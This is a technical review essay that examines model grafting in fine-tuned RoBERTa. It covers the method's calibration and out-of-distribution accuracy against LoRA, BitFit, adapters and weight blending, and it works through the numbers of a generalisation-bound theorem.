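Changing few weights can't fully explain the grafted model's calibration, because other methods that train few values are nearly as overconfident as full fine-tuning. The next table shows 4096-shot results averaged over SST-2, AG News, QNLI and QQP. The score is F1 for QQP and accuracy for the other tasks.

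| Method | Values trained or copied | Average score | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 88.2 | 8.6 |
| LoRA | 0.05% | 88.2 | 7.3 |
| Adapters, two designs | 0.05% | 88.3 and 88.1 | 8.7 and 7.7 |
| BitFit | 0.1% | 88.2 | 7.2 |
| Graft | 0.01% | 86.1 | 2.2 |
| Graft | 0.05% | 86.5 | 2.7 |
| Graft | 0.1% | 86.9 | 3.1 |
| Graft | 1% | 87.2 | 3.6 |
| Re-trained region | 0.01% | 87.2 | 2.8 |
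| Graft chosen by FISH mask | 0.01% | 73.3 | 13.3 |
| Random graft | 0.01% | 61.5 | 20.6 |

LoRA is an imperfect test of the idea, because it changes every weight in the matrices it is applied to. BitFit, which changes only the biases, is closer to a graft, but its ECE is still more than twice that of a 0.1% graft.

The optimisers also differ. Panigrahi and colleagues trained LoRA and the adapters with AdamW, following the papers that introduced those methods, but took the grafts from models trained with SGD. They name the optimiser as a possible cause of the gap, but it is unlikely to be the only one, because full fine-tuning with SGD produced the average ECE of 8.6. They presumably trained BitFit with SGD too, their default. A cleaner comparison would use one optimiser for every method and stop each run at the same training loss.

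ECE rises steadily as the grafted region grows, but most of the increase comes after the region passes 1% of the weights. Copying the remaining 99% adds one point to the average score and five points to the ECE. On SST-2, it leaves accuracy unchanged at 92.3% but raises ECE from 4.6 to 7.4. Most of the weight changes in these models therefore seem to make them more confident rather than better at the tasks.

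Re-training the region preserves most of the calibration benefit. Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that the region is "fundamentally suited to the task", but they did not test re-trained random regions, which might be just as well calibrated. Their accuracy results lack the same control.

### Overtraining and shrunken scores

Panigrahi and colleagues' method of training the full models encourages overconfidence. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident. The 4096-shot models reached 100% training accuracy. In the 64-shot setting, the training schedule makes 32 to 128 passes through the data.

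In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) applied prompt-based fine-tuning to RoBERTa-base and to T5-base, a model that reads a text and writes its answer. After accuracy levelled off, further training kept raising the models' confidence in both right and wrong answers, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose too. Adding more trainable parameters had a similar effect.

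Grafting could reduce this overconfidence simply by undoing part of the training. In a two-label task, let z be the difference between the scores of the two labels. The model's confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−|z|)). If a graft keeps a fraction α of the change that fine-tuning made to z, then

z_graft ≈ z_pre + α (z_ft − z_pre)

Suppose the difference between the two labels' logits is 0 in the pretrained model and 4 in the fine-tuned model, which gives the fine-tuned model a confidence of 98%. A graft that keeps half the change has a difference of 2, so it chooses the same label with 88% confidence. If α, the fraction of the change kept, were the same for every input, the graft would just be a less confident copy of the fine-tuned model.

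This shrinkage can explain only part of the results. On QNLI, the graft changes 11% of the labels, so α must vary from input to input. The pretrained model is also poorly calibrated. Random grafts, which leave it almost unchanged, get half of the QNLI answers right and have an ECE of 34.5, which suggests an average confidence of about 85%. Moving the fine-tuned scores back towards its scores wouldn't by itself produce good calibration.

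The same result complicates an explanation from *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023). The paper found that pretrained models are well calibrated when predicting hidden words, that they lose this calibration during fine-tuning, and that methods which preserve the pretrained features help calibrate the fine-tuned model. A graft keeps 99.99% of the pretrained weights, so it may be better calibrated for the same reason. But good calibration on general word prediction does not carry over to the QNLI prompt, and BitFit keeps nearly all the pretrained weights without improving calibration much.

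The mask search is a more likely source of the improvement. It minimises the loss on training examples, which small grafts can't fit perfectly. Panigrahi and colleagues report that a graft of about 5,000 weights is only about one point more accurate on training data than on test data. Suppose a model gets 85% of its training answers right. Its average logistic loss is 0.42 if it assigns 85% probability to each answer it gives, but 0.70 if it assigns 99%, because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a model that gets every training answer right, the same change lowers the loss from 0.16 to 0.01. The search therefore pushes a small graft towards probabilities that match its accuracy on the training data, and these remain roughly right on test data because the accuracy is almost the same.

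This account fits several of the results. The FISH mask isn't chosen by minimising the grafted model's loss, and its grafts are poorly calibrated. Training only the weights in the region produces well-calibrated models with a train–test gap of about one point. With just 128 examples, a region of several thousand weights can probably fit the training data much more closely, which would explain the weaker 64-shot results. Panigrahi and colleagues do not establish the cause. Reporting the training accuracy of the LoRA, adapter and BitFit models would be a simple check, since this account predicts they fit the training set almost perfectly.

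### Temperature scaling and early stopping

Temperature scaling is a much simpler way to reduce overconfidence. It divides all of a model's scores by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities. With two classes and T = 2, a score difference of 4 becomes 2, and the confidence falls from 98% to 88%. The order of the scores stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. Researchers choose T to minimise the loss on held-out examples. They can't use the training set if the model gets every training example right, because the best T there would make the model even more confident.

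Guo and colleagues found that this one-number adjustment was often the most effective of the methods they tested. It reduced an older sentiment model's ECE on SST-2 from 6.6 to 1.8. Chen and colleagues used it to reduce T5's ECE on MNLI from 8.4 to 2.8, while accuracy stayed at 86.5%. But the model's average confidence in its wrong answers fell only from 84% to 74%.

Panigrahi and colleagues report neither temperature scaling nor early stopping as a baseline. Even their shortened 4096-shot runs went on too long to serve as an early-stopping baseline. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) shows how much these omissions might matter. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned the same RoBERTa-base model for at most three passes through the data and stopped early based on its performance on held-out examples. The table compares the SNLI results.

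| Model | Training examples | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 4096-shot | 12,288 | 86.4 | 10.6 |
| Graft, 0.01% | 12,288 | 82.7 | 1.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, larger data | up to 150,000 | 88.6 | 5.1 |
| Graft, 0.03% | up to 150,000 | 85.9 | 1.4 |
| Desai and Durrett, full fine-tuning | 549,368 | 91.2 | 1.9 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 549,368 | 91.2 | 0.8 |

Desai and Durrett's model was already fairly well calibrated, and temperature scaling made its ECE lower than either graft's. The comparison is unfair to grafting because their model saw up to 45 times as much data. Still, it shows that fine-tuning all the weights doesn't have to produce an ECE of 10. A fair test would try both temperature scaling and grafting on the 4096-shot models. If temperature scaling lowered the QNLI model's ECE to 2 or 3, most people would prefer that model to a graft with an ECE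 of 1.0 and 3.3 points less accuracy.

In defence of grafting, Panigrahi and colleagues argue that recalibration needs held-out data, which few-shot settings lack. They cite Kumar and colleagues for the claim that reaching a calibration error of ε takes at least on the order of 1/ε² examples. But Kumar and colleagues say that this many examples is enough for scaling methods, not that it is the minimum. If we ignore the unknown constant, 128 held-out examples would give an error of about 9 points, lower than the average of 17.5 for 64-shot grafts on two-text tasks.

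Evidence on how much data temperature scaling needs is mixed. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) reports that temperature scaling still works well for two image models with small fractions of the usual validation sets. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), which also used images, found that every method it compared performed poorly with minimal validation data. A few-shot experiment may have less data in total than a tenth of a large image validation set.

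The argument about held-out data has two further weaknesses. Panigrahi and colleagues already used validation data to choose learning rates and batch sizes, and Guo and colleagues point out that one can fit T on the same data. Grafting also helps least in the few-shot setting, where the argument applies. Its largest reductions come from the 4096-shot experiments, where setting aside a few hundred examples would barely shrink the training set.

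### Later findings on training few values

Later work also found that training fewer values does not always improve calibration. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large, the bigger version of the model used for most grafts. LoRA had a lower ECE on QNLI (3.6 compared with 7.2) and MRPC (8.8 compared with 11.1), but a higher ECE on SST-2 (4.6 compared with 3.5) and RTE (12.4 compared with 10.4). The difference on RTE was smaller than the variation between runs of the fully fine-tuned model.

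Limiting what a model can learn may even make it underconfident. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports, from a single run, an ECE of 1.8 for full fine-tuning of RoBERTa on SNLI and about 15 for two sizes of LoRA. Average confidence was 96% for the fully fine-tuned model and 76% and 80% for the LoRA models. The LoRA models must have been underconfident unless their accuracy was below about two thirds, which would be very poor for RoBERTa on this task. ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so reports on grafts should also give average confidence.

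Researchers working with larger language models mostly report the opposite problem, overconfidence. *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence* (Marszałek, Bałazy et al., 2025) found standard LoRA overconfident and improved its calibration by learning a probability distribution over a small set of values instead of a single setting for each. *C-LoRA* (2025) improved the calibration of LLaMA2-7B by modelling uncertainty in the LoRA values, and found that adding temperature scaling afterwards did not always help. Both methods train few values, but their calibration improves because they represent uncertainty explicitly.

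Calibration also depends on the training data and on when training stops. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) traces overconfidence in models of up to 13 billion weights to training examples whose content the model already knew. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that calibration can change considerably after a single pass through the data, and recommends tuning early stopping with calibration in mind. The benefit of grafting therefore depends heavily on when the original fine-tuning run stopped. A model fine-tuned for only two or three passes might have much less overconfidence for grafting to remove.

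## Accuracy on data unlike the training data

A model that has learned to judge the tone of news phrases may not be able to judge restaurant reviews. Researchers test this by fine-tuning the model on one dataset and scoring it, without further training, on another with matching labels. Test data from a different source, or in a different task format, is called out-of-distribution (OOD). Panigrahi and colleagues found that 0.01% grafts score much higher on OOD data than the fine-tuned RoBERTa models they come from, but only when the two datasets differ a lot.

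### Large and small shifts

For the large shifts, models fine-tuned on MPQA's news phrases were tested on customer reviews from Yelp and film reviews from SST-2. Models fine-tuned on QNLI's question–sentence pairs were tested on pairs of statements from MNLI and SNLI. QNLI has only two labels, so the researchers kept only the MNLI and SNLI pairs in which one statement implies or contradicts the other. Guessing gets about half of these right. The table gives 4096-shot accuracy in percent.

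| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Fine-tuned model | Graft, 0.01% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA | Yelp | 74.2 | 83.7 | +9.5 |
| MPQA | SST-2 | 77.6 | 84.6 | +7.0 |
| QNLI | MNLI | 65.7 | 71.8 | +6.1 |
| QNLI | SNLI | 62.1 | 80.1 | +18.0 |
| **Average, OOD** | | 69.9 | 80.1 | +10.2 |
| **Average, original tasks** | | 88.5 | 86.4 | −2.1 |

On average, the grafts score about 10 points higher than the fine-tuned models on unfamiliar data and about 2 points lower on the task they come from. The paper's text gives the QNLI graft's advantage as around 5%, which matches the result on MNLI but is far below the one on SNLI. The fine-tuned models' scores vary between runs by 5.7 points on SNLI and 4.9 on SST-2, so the 18-point gain is more reliable than the 7-point one.

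These four results are not fully independent, because they come from only two source tasks and each pair of rows tests the same fine-tuned models. If something unusual happened during RoBERTa's fine-tuning on QNLI, it would affect both the MNLI and SNLI scores.

QNLI's negative label may be a problem because a sentence that doesn't answer a question can be about a different topic, while a statement that contradicts another is usually about the same one. A model that has learned to predict "yes" whenever two texts closely match in topic would do well on QNLI and badly on contradictions. Counting how often each model predicts "yes" on SNLI would test this explanation, but Panigrahi and colleagues report only accuracy.

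Grafting adds little or no accuracy when the new data is similar to the training data. The fine-tuned model already transfers well from SST-2 to IMDb, which are both film reviews, and from MNLI to SNLI. The source task also matters more than the method here. A graft trained on SST-2 gets 89.5% on Yelp, about six points more than one trained on MPQA.

In one of the large-shift experiments, the fine-tuned model fell further behind the graft as the number of training examples grew. More examples also meant more training steps, up to a cap, so the extra data may not be the cause.

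### The size of the region

OOD accuracy falls steadily as the region grows, while accuracy on the original tasks mostly rises.

| Share of weights copied | Original tasks | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 86.4 | 80.1 |
| 0.05% | 87.4 | 78.9 |
| 0.1% | 87.3 | 78.2 |
| 1% | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| 100% | 88.5 | 69.9 |

Copying the last 99% of the weights raises accuracy on the original tasks by 0.8 points but lowers accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.8 points. When the model is fine-tuned on MPQA, a 0.05% graft scores 88.8% on that task, compared with 88.9% for the fully fine-tuned model, and beats the fully fine-tuned model by 7.4 points on Yelp and 5.5 on SST-2.

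For SST-2, the random grafts' score of 77.8% again serves as a rough baseline for the pretrained model. Full fine-tuning on MPQA gives 77.6%, so it leaves RoBERTa no better at film reviews than it was before. The graft raises the score to 84.6%, a gain nearly half as large as fine-tuning on SST-2 itself would bring. So on this pair the graft avoids damage and also carries over a useful ability that the full set of weight changes somehow cancels out.

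There is no pretrained baseline for the two-label versions of MNLI and SNLI. If the pretrained model already scored well above 50% on them, part of the graft's advantage over the fine-tuned model would come from keeping ability that fine-tuning had destroyed.

### Re-trained regions, BitFit, LoRA and adapters

Changing few weights is not enough to get the benefit. The next table compares several methods after training on QNLI.

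| Method | Values trained or copied | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 65.7 | 62.1 |
| Graft | 0.01% | 71.8 | 80.1 |
| Graft | 1% | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| Re-trained region | 0.01% | 67.0 | 66.4 |
| BitFit | 0.1% | 60.5 | 57.4 |
| LoRA, smallest | 0.05% | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| LoRA, largest | 0.4% | 64.2 | 68.5 |
| Adapters, two designs | 0.4% | 61.9 and 66.5 | 61.8 and 68.1 |

The most informative comparison is between the graft and the re-trained region, because both change the same weights of the pretrained network. Re-training does better than the graft on QNLI, the source task, but its gain is only about a quarter of the graft's on SNLI and a fifth on MNLI. BitFit transfers worse than full fine-tuning. When the source is SST-2, all three methods are within a point of each other on Yelp and IMDb.

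Averaged over all four large-shift tests, eleven settings of LoRA and adapters score between 62.1% and 74.1%. Six of them beat full fine-tuning, which scores 69.9%, and five fall below it. All eleven score below the 1% graft. Larger versions of LoRA and adapters mostly transfer better than smaller ones, while grafts show the opposite pattern.

As with calibration, using AdamW instead of SGD could explain some of the gap for LoRA and the adapters, but probably not for BitFit and the re-trained region.

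### Blending the two models

A simpler method achieves much the same effect without selecting any weights. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed WiSE-FT, which places every weight part of the way between its pretrained and fine-tuned values:

θ_pre + α (θ_ft − θ_pre), with α between 0 and 1

This is the grafting formula with every mask entry set to the same fraction, α. The result is the pretrained model when α = 0 and the fine-tuned model when α = 1.

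Wortsman and colleagues tested it on CLIP, which can classify images without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, then tested the fine-tuned model on five variants of the dataset that include sketches, artworks and objects in unusual settings.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
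| Blend, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The blend is more accurate than both the pretrained and fine-tuned models on the shifted images, and it loses no accuracy on ImageNet. Blending works here because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and, in these models, accuracy stays high all along the line between the two sets of weights. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces one that does no better than chance.

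Wortsman and colleagues looked for the reason in a simpler case. They fine-tuned only the last layer, so blending the two models' weights was the same as averaging their scores. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, while the pretrained model was more confident on most of the shifted sets. The average therefore tends to follow whichever model is better suited to the image.

On text tasks, Panigrahi and colleagues compared grafting with WiSE-FT, which blends the fine-tuned model's weights with the pretrained model's. When they transferred a model between inference tasks, the best blend scored 80.5% on the original task and 79.6% on the new one, while the best graft scored 84.2% and 80.0%. The graft therefore did about as well on unfamiliar data and lost much less accuracy on the original task. On a pair of sentiment tasks, WiSE-FT had the better trade-off. Blending the grafted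 model with the pretrained one, which the researchers call WiSE-Graft, roughly matched WiSE-FT there.

These "optimal" points seem to come from curves drawn with the test results. Someone without labelled examples of the new data couldn't choose α or the region size that way. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 as a default for WiSE-FT, and a fair comparison would also fix the region size in advance.

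The size of the gain also depends on how well the fine-tuned model transfers. In the CLIP experiments, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies as much as 8 points apart on shifted data. Panigrahi and colleagues chose their learning rates on validation data from the original task, which can't reveal such a difference. Another equally reasonable choice could reduce the 10-point average gain.

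### A core skill, or a smaller change

Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that grafting has captured "core" skills. In their view, fine-tuning teaches a model both the task and the quirks of one dataset. The small region holds mostly what the model learned about the task, so copying only that region leaves many of the quirks behind.

The rival explanation is that any model closer to the pretrained one transfers better, regardless of which weights have changed. Pretraining covers far more varied text than a fine-tuning dataset, so undoing part of fine-tuning should restore some of that breadth. WiSE-FT is good evidence for this view because it matches the graft on unfamiliar inference data while changing every weight. Good transfer alone therefore can't show that a skill is located in a few thousand weights.

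*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a new output layer on top of a frozen network. Across ten image datasets, full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing on data like the training data (85% vs. 83%), but lower accuracy on data unlike it (59% vs. 66%).

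Their explanation uses a network with two linear layers, which predicts

f(x) = vᵀBx

where B turns the input x into features and v is the output layer. For squared error, the gradient with respect to B is built from the training inputs. Training therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves those in unrelated directions as they were. Meanwhile v adapts to the changed features. On a new kind of input, the adapted output layer meets features that have not changed to match it, and the predictions go wrong. Training the output layer first and the whole network afterwards reduced the problem, and raised OOD accuracy by 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

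In those experiments, full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing only when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large, which resembles the pattern for grafts. But the mechanism only partly applies to RoBERTa. Although fine-tuning can still distort the features, the prompt-based models start with a working output layer that stays frozen, so no new layer adapts to the distorted features.

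Closeness to the pretrained network can be measured by the overall size of the weight change. By this measure, a graft is never further from the pretrained network than the fine-tuned model is, and it is usually far closer. If every weight had moved by the same amount, a 0.01% graft would be one hundredth of the distance away, because distance grows with the square root of the number of changed weights. Real regions favour weights that moved more, so the true figure is higher. A blend at one hundredth of the distance would have α = 0.01 and would hardly have learned QNLI. The blend that scored 80.5% on QNLI must have moved much further, yet it transferred about as well as the graft, so distance in weights is unlikely to be what the two have in common.

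Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, reached a similar conclusion with CLIP. They argue that what matters is how far the model's outputs move on unfamiliar inputs:

E_x |f_θ(x) − f_0(x)|²

where f_0 is the pretrained model, f_θ the fine-tuned one, and the average runs over OOD images. They altered the pretrained model along ten random directions, keeping the size of each step equal. Steps chosen to limit the change in outputs consistently preserved OOD accuracy, while steps chosen by distance in weights or internal features did not always do so. Existing methods that pull a model back towards its pretrained weights also helped some versions of CLIP and not others. Wortsman and colleagues had likewise found that such a pull, applied during training, never matched the best blends.

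Keeping the fine-tuned weights within a set distance of the pretrained ones can improve OOD accuracy, even if the distance itself predicts little. *LARGO* describes two methods that do this, and reports that one of them, which learns a separate limit for each layer, had better OOD accuracy than existing fine-tuning methods.

An output-based version of the rival explanation accounts for both grafts and blends, but it does not easily explain the re-trained region's results. That model is nearly as well calibrated on QNLI as the graft, so its outputs there are not extreme, yet it scores 14 points lower than the graft on SNLI. The "core skill" account can explain this gap, because during full fine-tuning millions of other weights can learn the dataset's quirks, and the graft discards those weights. When only the region can change, the same few thousand weights have to learn both the skill and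 the quirks.

This is the best evidence that the copied values themselves are special, but it comes from one source task, and the re-trained model's scores on SNLI vary by 7 points between runs. Nobody has measured how far the re-trained model's outputs moved on SNLI, and they might have moved much further than the graft's. A more decisive experiment would compare the accuracy of a graft, a blend and a re-trained region that all change the outputs by the same amount on unlabelled out-of-distribution text. If the graft were still more accurate across many source tasks, that would be strong evidence against the rival explanation.

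### Newer evidence on sparse updates

The most direct support for small updates since 2023 comes from work on images. In *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a few thousand chosen weights of a CLIP model that has 86 million weights. They used five benchmarks, each containing several kinds of image, and tested on each kind in turn after training on the others. Average accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 72.2% for full fine-tuning.

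On three of the benchmarks, they also compared the method with other small updates.

| Method | Weights trained | Average accuracy on unseen kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 86 million | 85.0 |
| Adapters | 160,000 | 81.6 |
| LoRA | 150,000 or more | 87.4 |
| Selected weights | about 2,200 | 88.2 |

These regions are even smaller than the 2023 ones, and they lie in the first matrix of the feed-forward parts, as did many of RoBERTa's grafted weights. But Pan and colleagues train the weights instead of copying them, which lost most of the benefit in RoBERTa. Their selection rule may explain the better result. It keeps only weights with large gradients in every training domain, then drops those whose gradients vary most between domains. A mask search on QNLI alone can't separate general features of the task from peculiarities of QNLI.

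The selection rule affected the results. Choosing weights by their summed gradients gave lower accuracy, although both versions improved as the selection shrank. On one benchmark, accuracy peaked at 84.5% when the rule was limited to the top 0.01% of each layer's weights, and was lower at 0.001%. Pan and colleagues tuned the selection size, learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) for each dataset. They took the LoRA and adapter scores from an earlier paper, so the one-point lead over LoRA could easily come from tuning.

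In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage for small updates as a class. They fine-tuned an image model pretrained on ImageNet with seven methods, including full fine-tuning, BitFit, LoRA and adapters. They trained on one kind of image and measured accuracy on that kind and on others throughout training. OOD accuracy closely tracked ordinary accuracy, with no trade-off. If that held generally, a graft that lost accuracy on its own task should lose OOD accuracy too. However, their model was pretrained differently from CLIP, and Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning can transfer better than linear probing when the pretrained features are weaker.

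Most recent evidence for large language models concerns forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. This is a different test, since a model could keep its old abilities and still fail to apply the new one to unfamiliar data. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) reports that training a selected part of the weight matrices on mathematics left commonsense accuracy more than 5% higher than full fine-tuning did, and 12% higher than LoRA with the same number of trained values. LoRA also lacked the benefit in the 2023 experiments.

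The choice of weights also affects forgetting. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) compares rules for choosing which part of a network to freeze. In a small image network with 70% of its units frozen, one rule kept 5.2 points more accuracy on the old task than another, with similar accuracy on the new one. According to the paper, a frozen unit can still behave differently if the trainable weights feeding into it change. Similarly, a graft leaves nearly all the weights at their pretrained values, but the copied weights change the inputs those weights process.

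Studies of forgetting also cast doubt on weight distance as an explanation. In a small image experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task, measured by KL divergence, explained 96%. In their language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

Even that measure is less dependable in other studies. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and losses on other tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with six models in each comparison. Both papers measured the shift on data related to the new task. For grafts, the shift on the unfamiliar data itself is probably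 more relevant, as Yuan and colleagues argue.

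## The theoretical argument that small regions generalise

Panigrahi and colleagues also use grafting to address the older question of why a model with tens of millions of trainable weights does well on new examples after training on only a few thousand. They prove a bound on the test error of models that differ from the pretrained network in only a few weights. With realistic numbers the bound is far too large to be informative, so their argument relies on a measurement instead.

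### Why classical bounds fail

In the 4096-shot setting, fine-tuning on QNLI adjusts 85 million weights using 8,192 examples. The model then gets every training example right and about 88% of the test examples. Such a flexible model could have memorised the training examples, so its perfect score on them doesn't guarantee a good test score. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports an experiment in which image classifiers did memorise their training data. The researchers replaced all the training labels with random ones and kept the training settings the same. The networks still learned to reproduce the labels perfectly, but they did no better than guessing on new images.

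Classical theory guards against memorisation by considering every model that training could have produced. If Θ is the set of these models, the bound has roughly this form:

L_test(θ_ft) ≲ min_Θ L_test(θ) + max_Θ |L_test(θ) − L_train(θ)|

L_train is the average loss on the training examples and L_test is the expected loss on new ones. The first term is the test loss of the best model in Θ, and the second is the largest train–test gap of any model in Θ. On QNLI the second term is at least 12 points, because the fine-tuned model is in Θ and has a gap that large. If Θ also contains models that memorise the training examples and get most new ones wrong, the second term is much larger.

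A bound is vacuous if it is trivially true, such as an upper limit above 100% on an error rate. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the vacuous bounds for language models largely to the models' enormous number of parameters.

Removing from Θ the models that training would never choose can also fail to give a useful bound. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, using examples in which Θ contains only models that gradient descent picks, all with a test error below some small ε. Even then, a two-sided bound of this kind can't guarantee a gap smaller than about 1 − ε. The models in these examples have mostly simple decision boundaries, but with "microscopic complexities" that make the bound this loose.

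### A simpler stand-in

Another approach is to bound the test error of a simpler model that behaves much like the trained one. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) did this in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* by compressing a trained network into one with few adjustable values. Anything fixed before training, such as the network's starting weights, adds nothing to the bound. In a graft, the pretrained weights are fixed before fine-tuning, so the bound depends on the few thousand changed weights and not on the other 85 million.

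Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, split the trained model's gap into three parts. For a trained model f and a stand-in g, the gap L_test(f) − L_train(f) equals

[L_test(f) − L_test(g)] + [L_test(g) − L_train(g)] + [L_train(g) − L_train(f)]

On QNLI, the fine-tuned model has a test error of 12.0% and the graft 15.3%. If the graft's train–test gap is one point, its training error is 14.3%. The fine-tuned model's 12.0% is then the sum of the difference between the two test errors (−3.3), the graft's gap (1.0) and the graft's training error (14.3). So the graft has a small gap because it makes many more mistakes on the training data than the fine-tuned model does.

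### The theorem

The main theorem of Panigrahi and colleagues covers models with a re-trained region, γ, of s weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, it states that

L_test(θ(γ)) − L_test(θ\*) ≤ 2 max |L_test(q̄(θ̃(γ))) − L_train(q̄(θ̃(γ)))| + [L_test(θ\*(γ)) − L_test(θ\*)] + 4ε₁

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ(γ) is the re-trained model.
- θ\*(γ) is the model with the lowest test loss among those that change only the region.
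- θ\* is the model with the lowest test loss when every weight can change.
- θ̃(γ) is any model that changes only the region, and the maximum runs over all of them.
- q̄ rounds each weight in the region to one of q allowed values.
- ε₁ is the most that this rounding can change the loss on any example.

The left side is how much worse the re-trained model does on new data than the best possible model. The first term on the right, the variance term, limits how far training scores can differ from scores on new data when only the region changes. The bracketed bias term is the unavoidable loss in performance from changing so few weights. Enlarging the region reduces the bias term but increases the variance term. The last term is the quantisation error, which is zero if the q values are all the numbers that the computer can store.

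With probability at least 1 − δ, the variance term is no larger than

2√((s log q + log Θ_n + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of training examples, log is the natural logarithm, and Θ_n is now a number: how many different regions the mask search could return from different training sets of size n.

An ordinary graft needs one more assumption, because its values come from full fine-tuning and may not be the best ones for the region alone. Panigrahi and colleagues assume that the graft's training loss is at most ε₂ higher than the re-trained model's, which adds ε₂ to the right side of the bound. They concede that the assumption looks rather strong but say their experiments support it. On QNLI, the re-trained model scores 2.7 points higher than the graft on test data. If both have similar train–test gaps, ε₂ is also about 2.7 points, which is small but not negligible.

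### Why the bound holds

The first half of the proof compares the re-trained model with θ\*(γ), the best model for the same region. Let G be the largest train–test gap among the rounded models. Going from a model's test loss to its training loss costs at most G, plus 2ε₁ for rounding the weights and undoing the rounding. This gives

L_test(θ(γ)) ≤ L_train(θ(γ)) + G + 2ε₁ ≤ L_train(θ\*(γ)) + G + 2ε₁ ≤ L_test(θ\*(γ)) + 2G + 4ε₁

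The middle step assumes that re-training finds the region's lowest possible training loss, which real training only approximates. Subtracting L_test(θ\*) from both ends gives the theorem.

The second half limits G by counting models. For a single model chosen before anyone sees the data, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a gap larger than t at no more than 2e^(−2nt²). There are q^s ways to set the values in one region and Θ_n possible regions, so there are at most Θ_n q^s models. The chance that at least one of them has a gap larger than t is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

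2 Θ_n q^s e^(−2nt²)

This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = √((s log q + log Θ_n + log(2/δ)) / 2n)

Panigrahi and colleagues' version is slightly looser, without the 2 in front of n.

The count has to include Θ_n because the search selects the region using the same examples later used to measure the training loss. Someone who tries a thousand regions and keeps the one with the best training score is partly selecting for luck. In a method such as BitFit, where the choice to train the biases is made in advance, Θ_n = 1.

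Panigrahi and colleagues expect log Θ_n to be much smaller than s, because searches on different samples of a task's data return heavily overlapping regions. Overlap alone doesn't establish this, because even if every region shared 90% of its 8,500 weights with one common region, there would be enough ways to choose the other 850 for log Θ_n to exceed 8,500.

### Putting in numbers

For a 0.01% region in RoBERTa, s is about 8,500. If each weight is a 32-bit number, q = 2³² and log q = 22.2, so s log q is about 188,500. With n = 8,192, the variance bound is 2√(188,500 / 8,192), or about 9.6. The loss can't exceed 1, so a bound of 9.6 doesn't constrain it.

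The table leaves out log Θ_n and log(1/δ), which would only make the bounds larger.

| Weights that can change | Number of weights | Training examples | Bits per weight | Variance bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85 million | 8,192 | 32 | 960 |
| Biases (BitFit) | 85,000 | 8,192 | 32 | 30 |
| 0.01% region | 8,500 | 8,192 | 32 | 9.6 |
| 0.01% region | 8,500 | 8,192 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.03% region, larger QNLI data | 25,500 | 100,000 | 32 | 4.8 |

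The bound is a hundred times smaller for the region than for the whole network, but even storing each weight in a single bit would not bring it below 1. At 32 bits per weight, n would have to exceed roughly 750,000 for the bound to fall below 1, and SNLI has roughly 550,000 training pairs. The tighter form of the inequality halves that requirement, to about 377,000. The uncertainty about Θ_n matters much less, since counting every possible region of 8,500 weights would raise the bound from 9.6 to 11.6.

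Later bounds are informative because they use much more compact models and usually far more data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, replaced the count of models with the number of bits needed to describe the one that training found:

L_test ≤ L_train + √((C log 2 + 2 log C + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here C is the compressed size in bits, and the loss again lies between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points with 8,192 examples would require C to be about 220 bits or less. A 0.01% graft needs around 125,000 bits to list which weights it changes and another 272,000 to store their 32-bit values.

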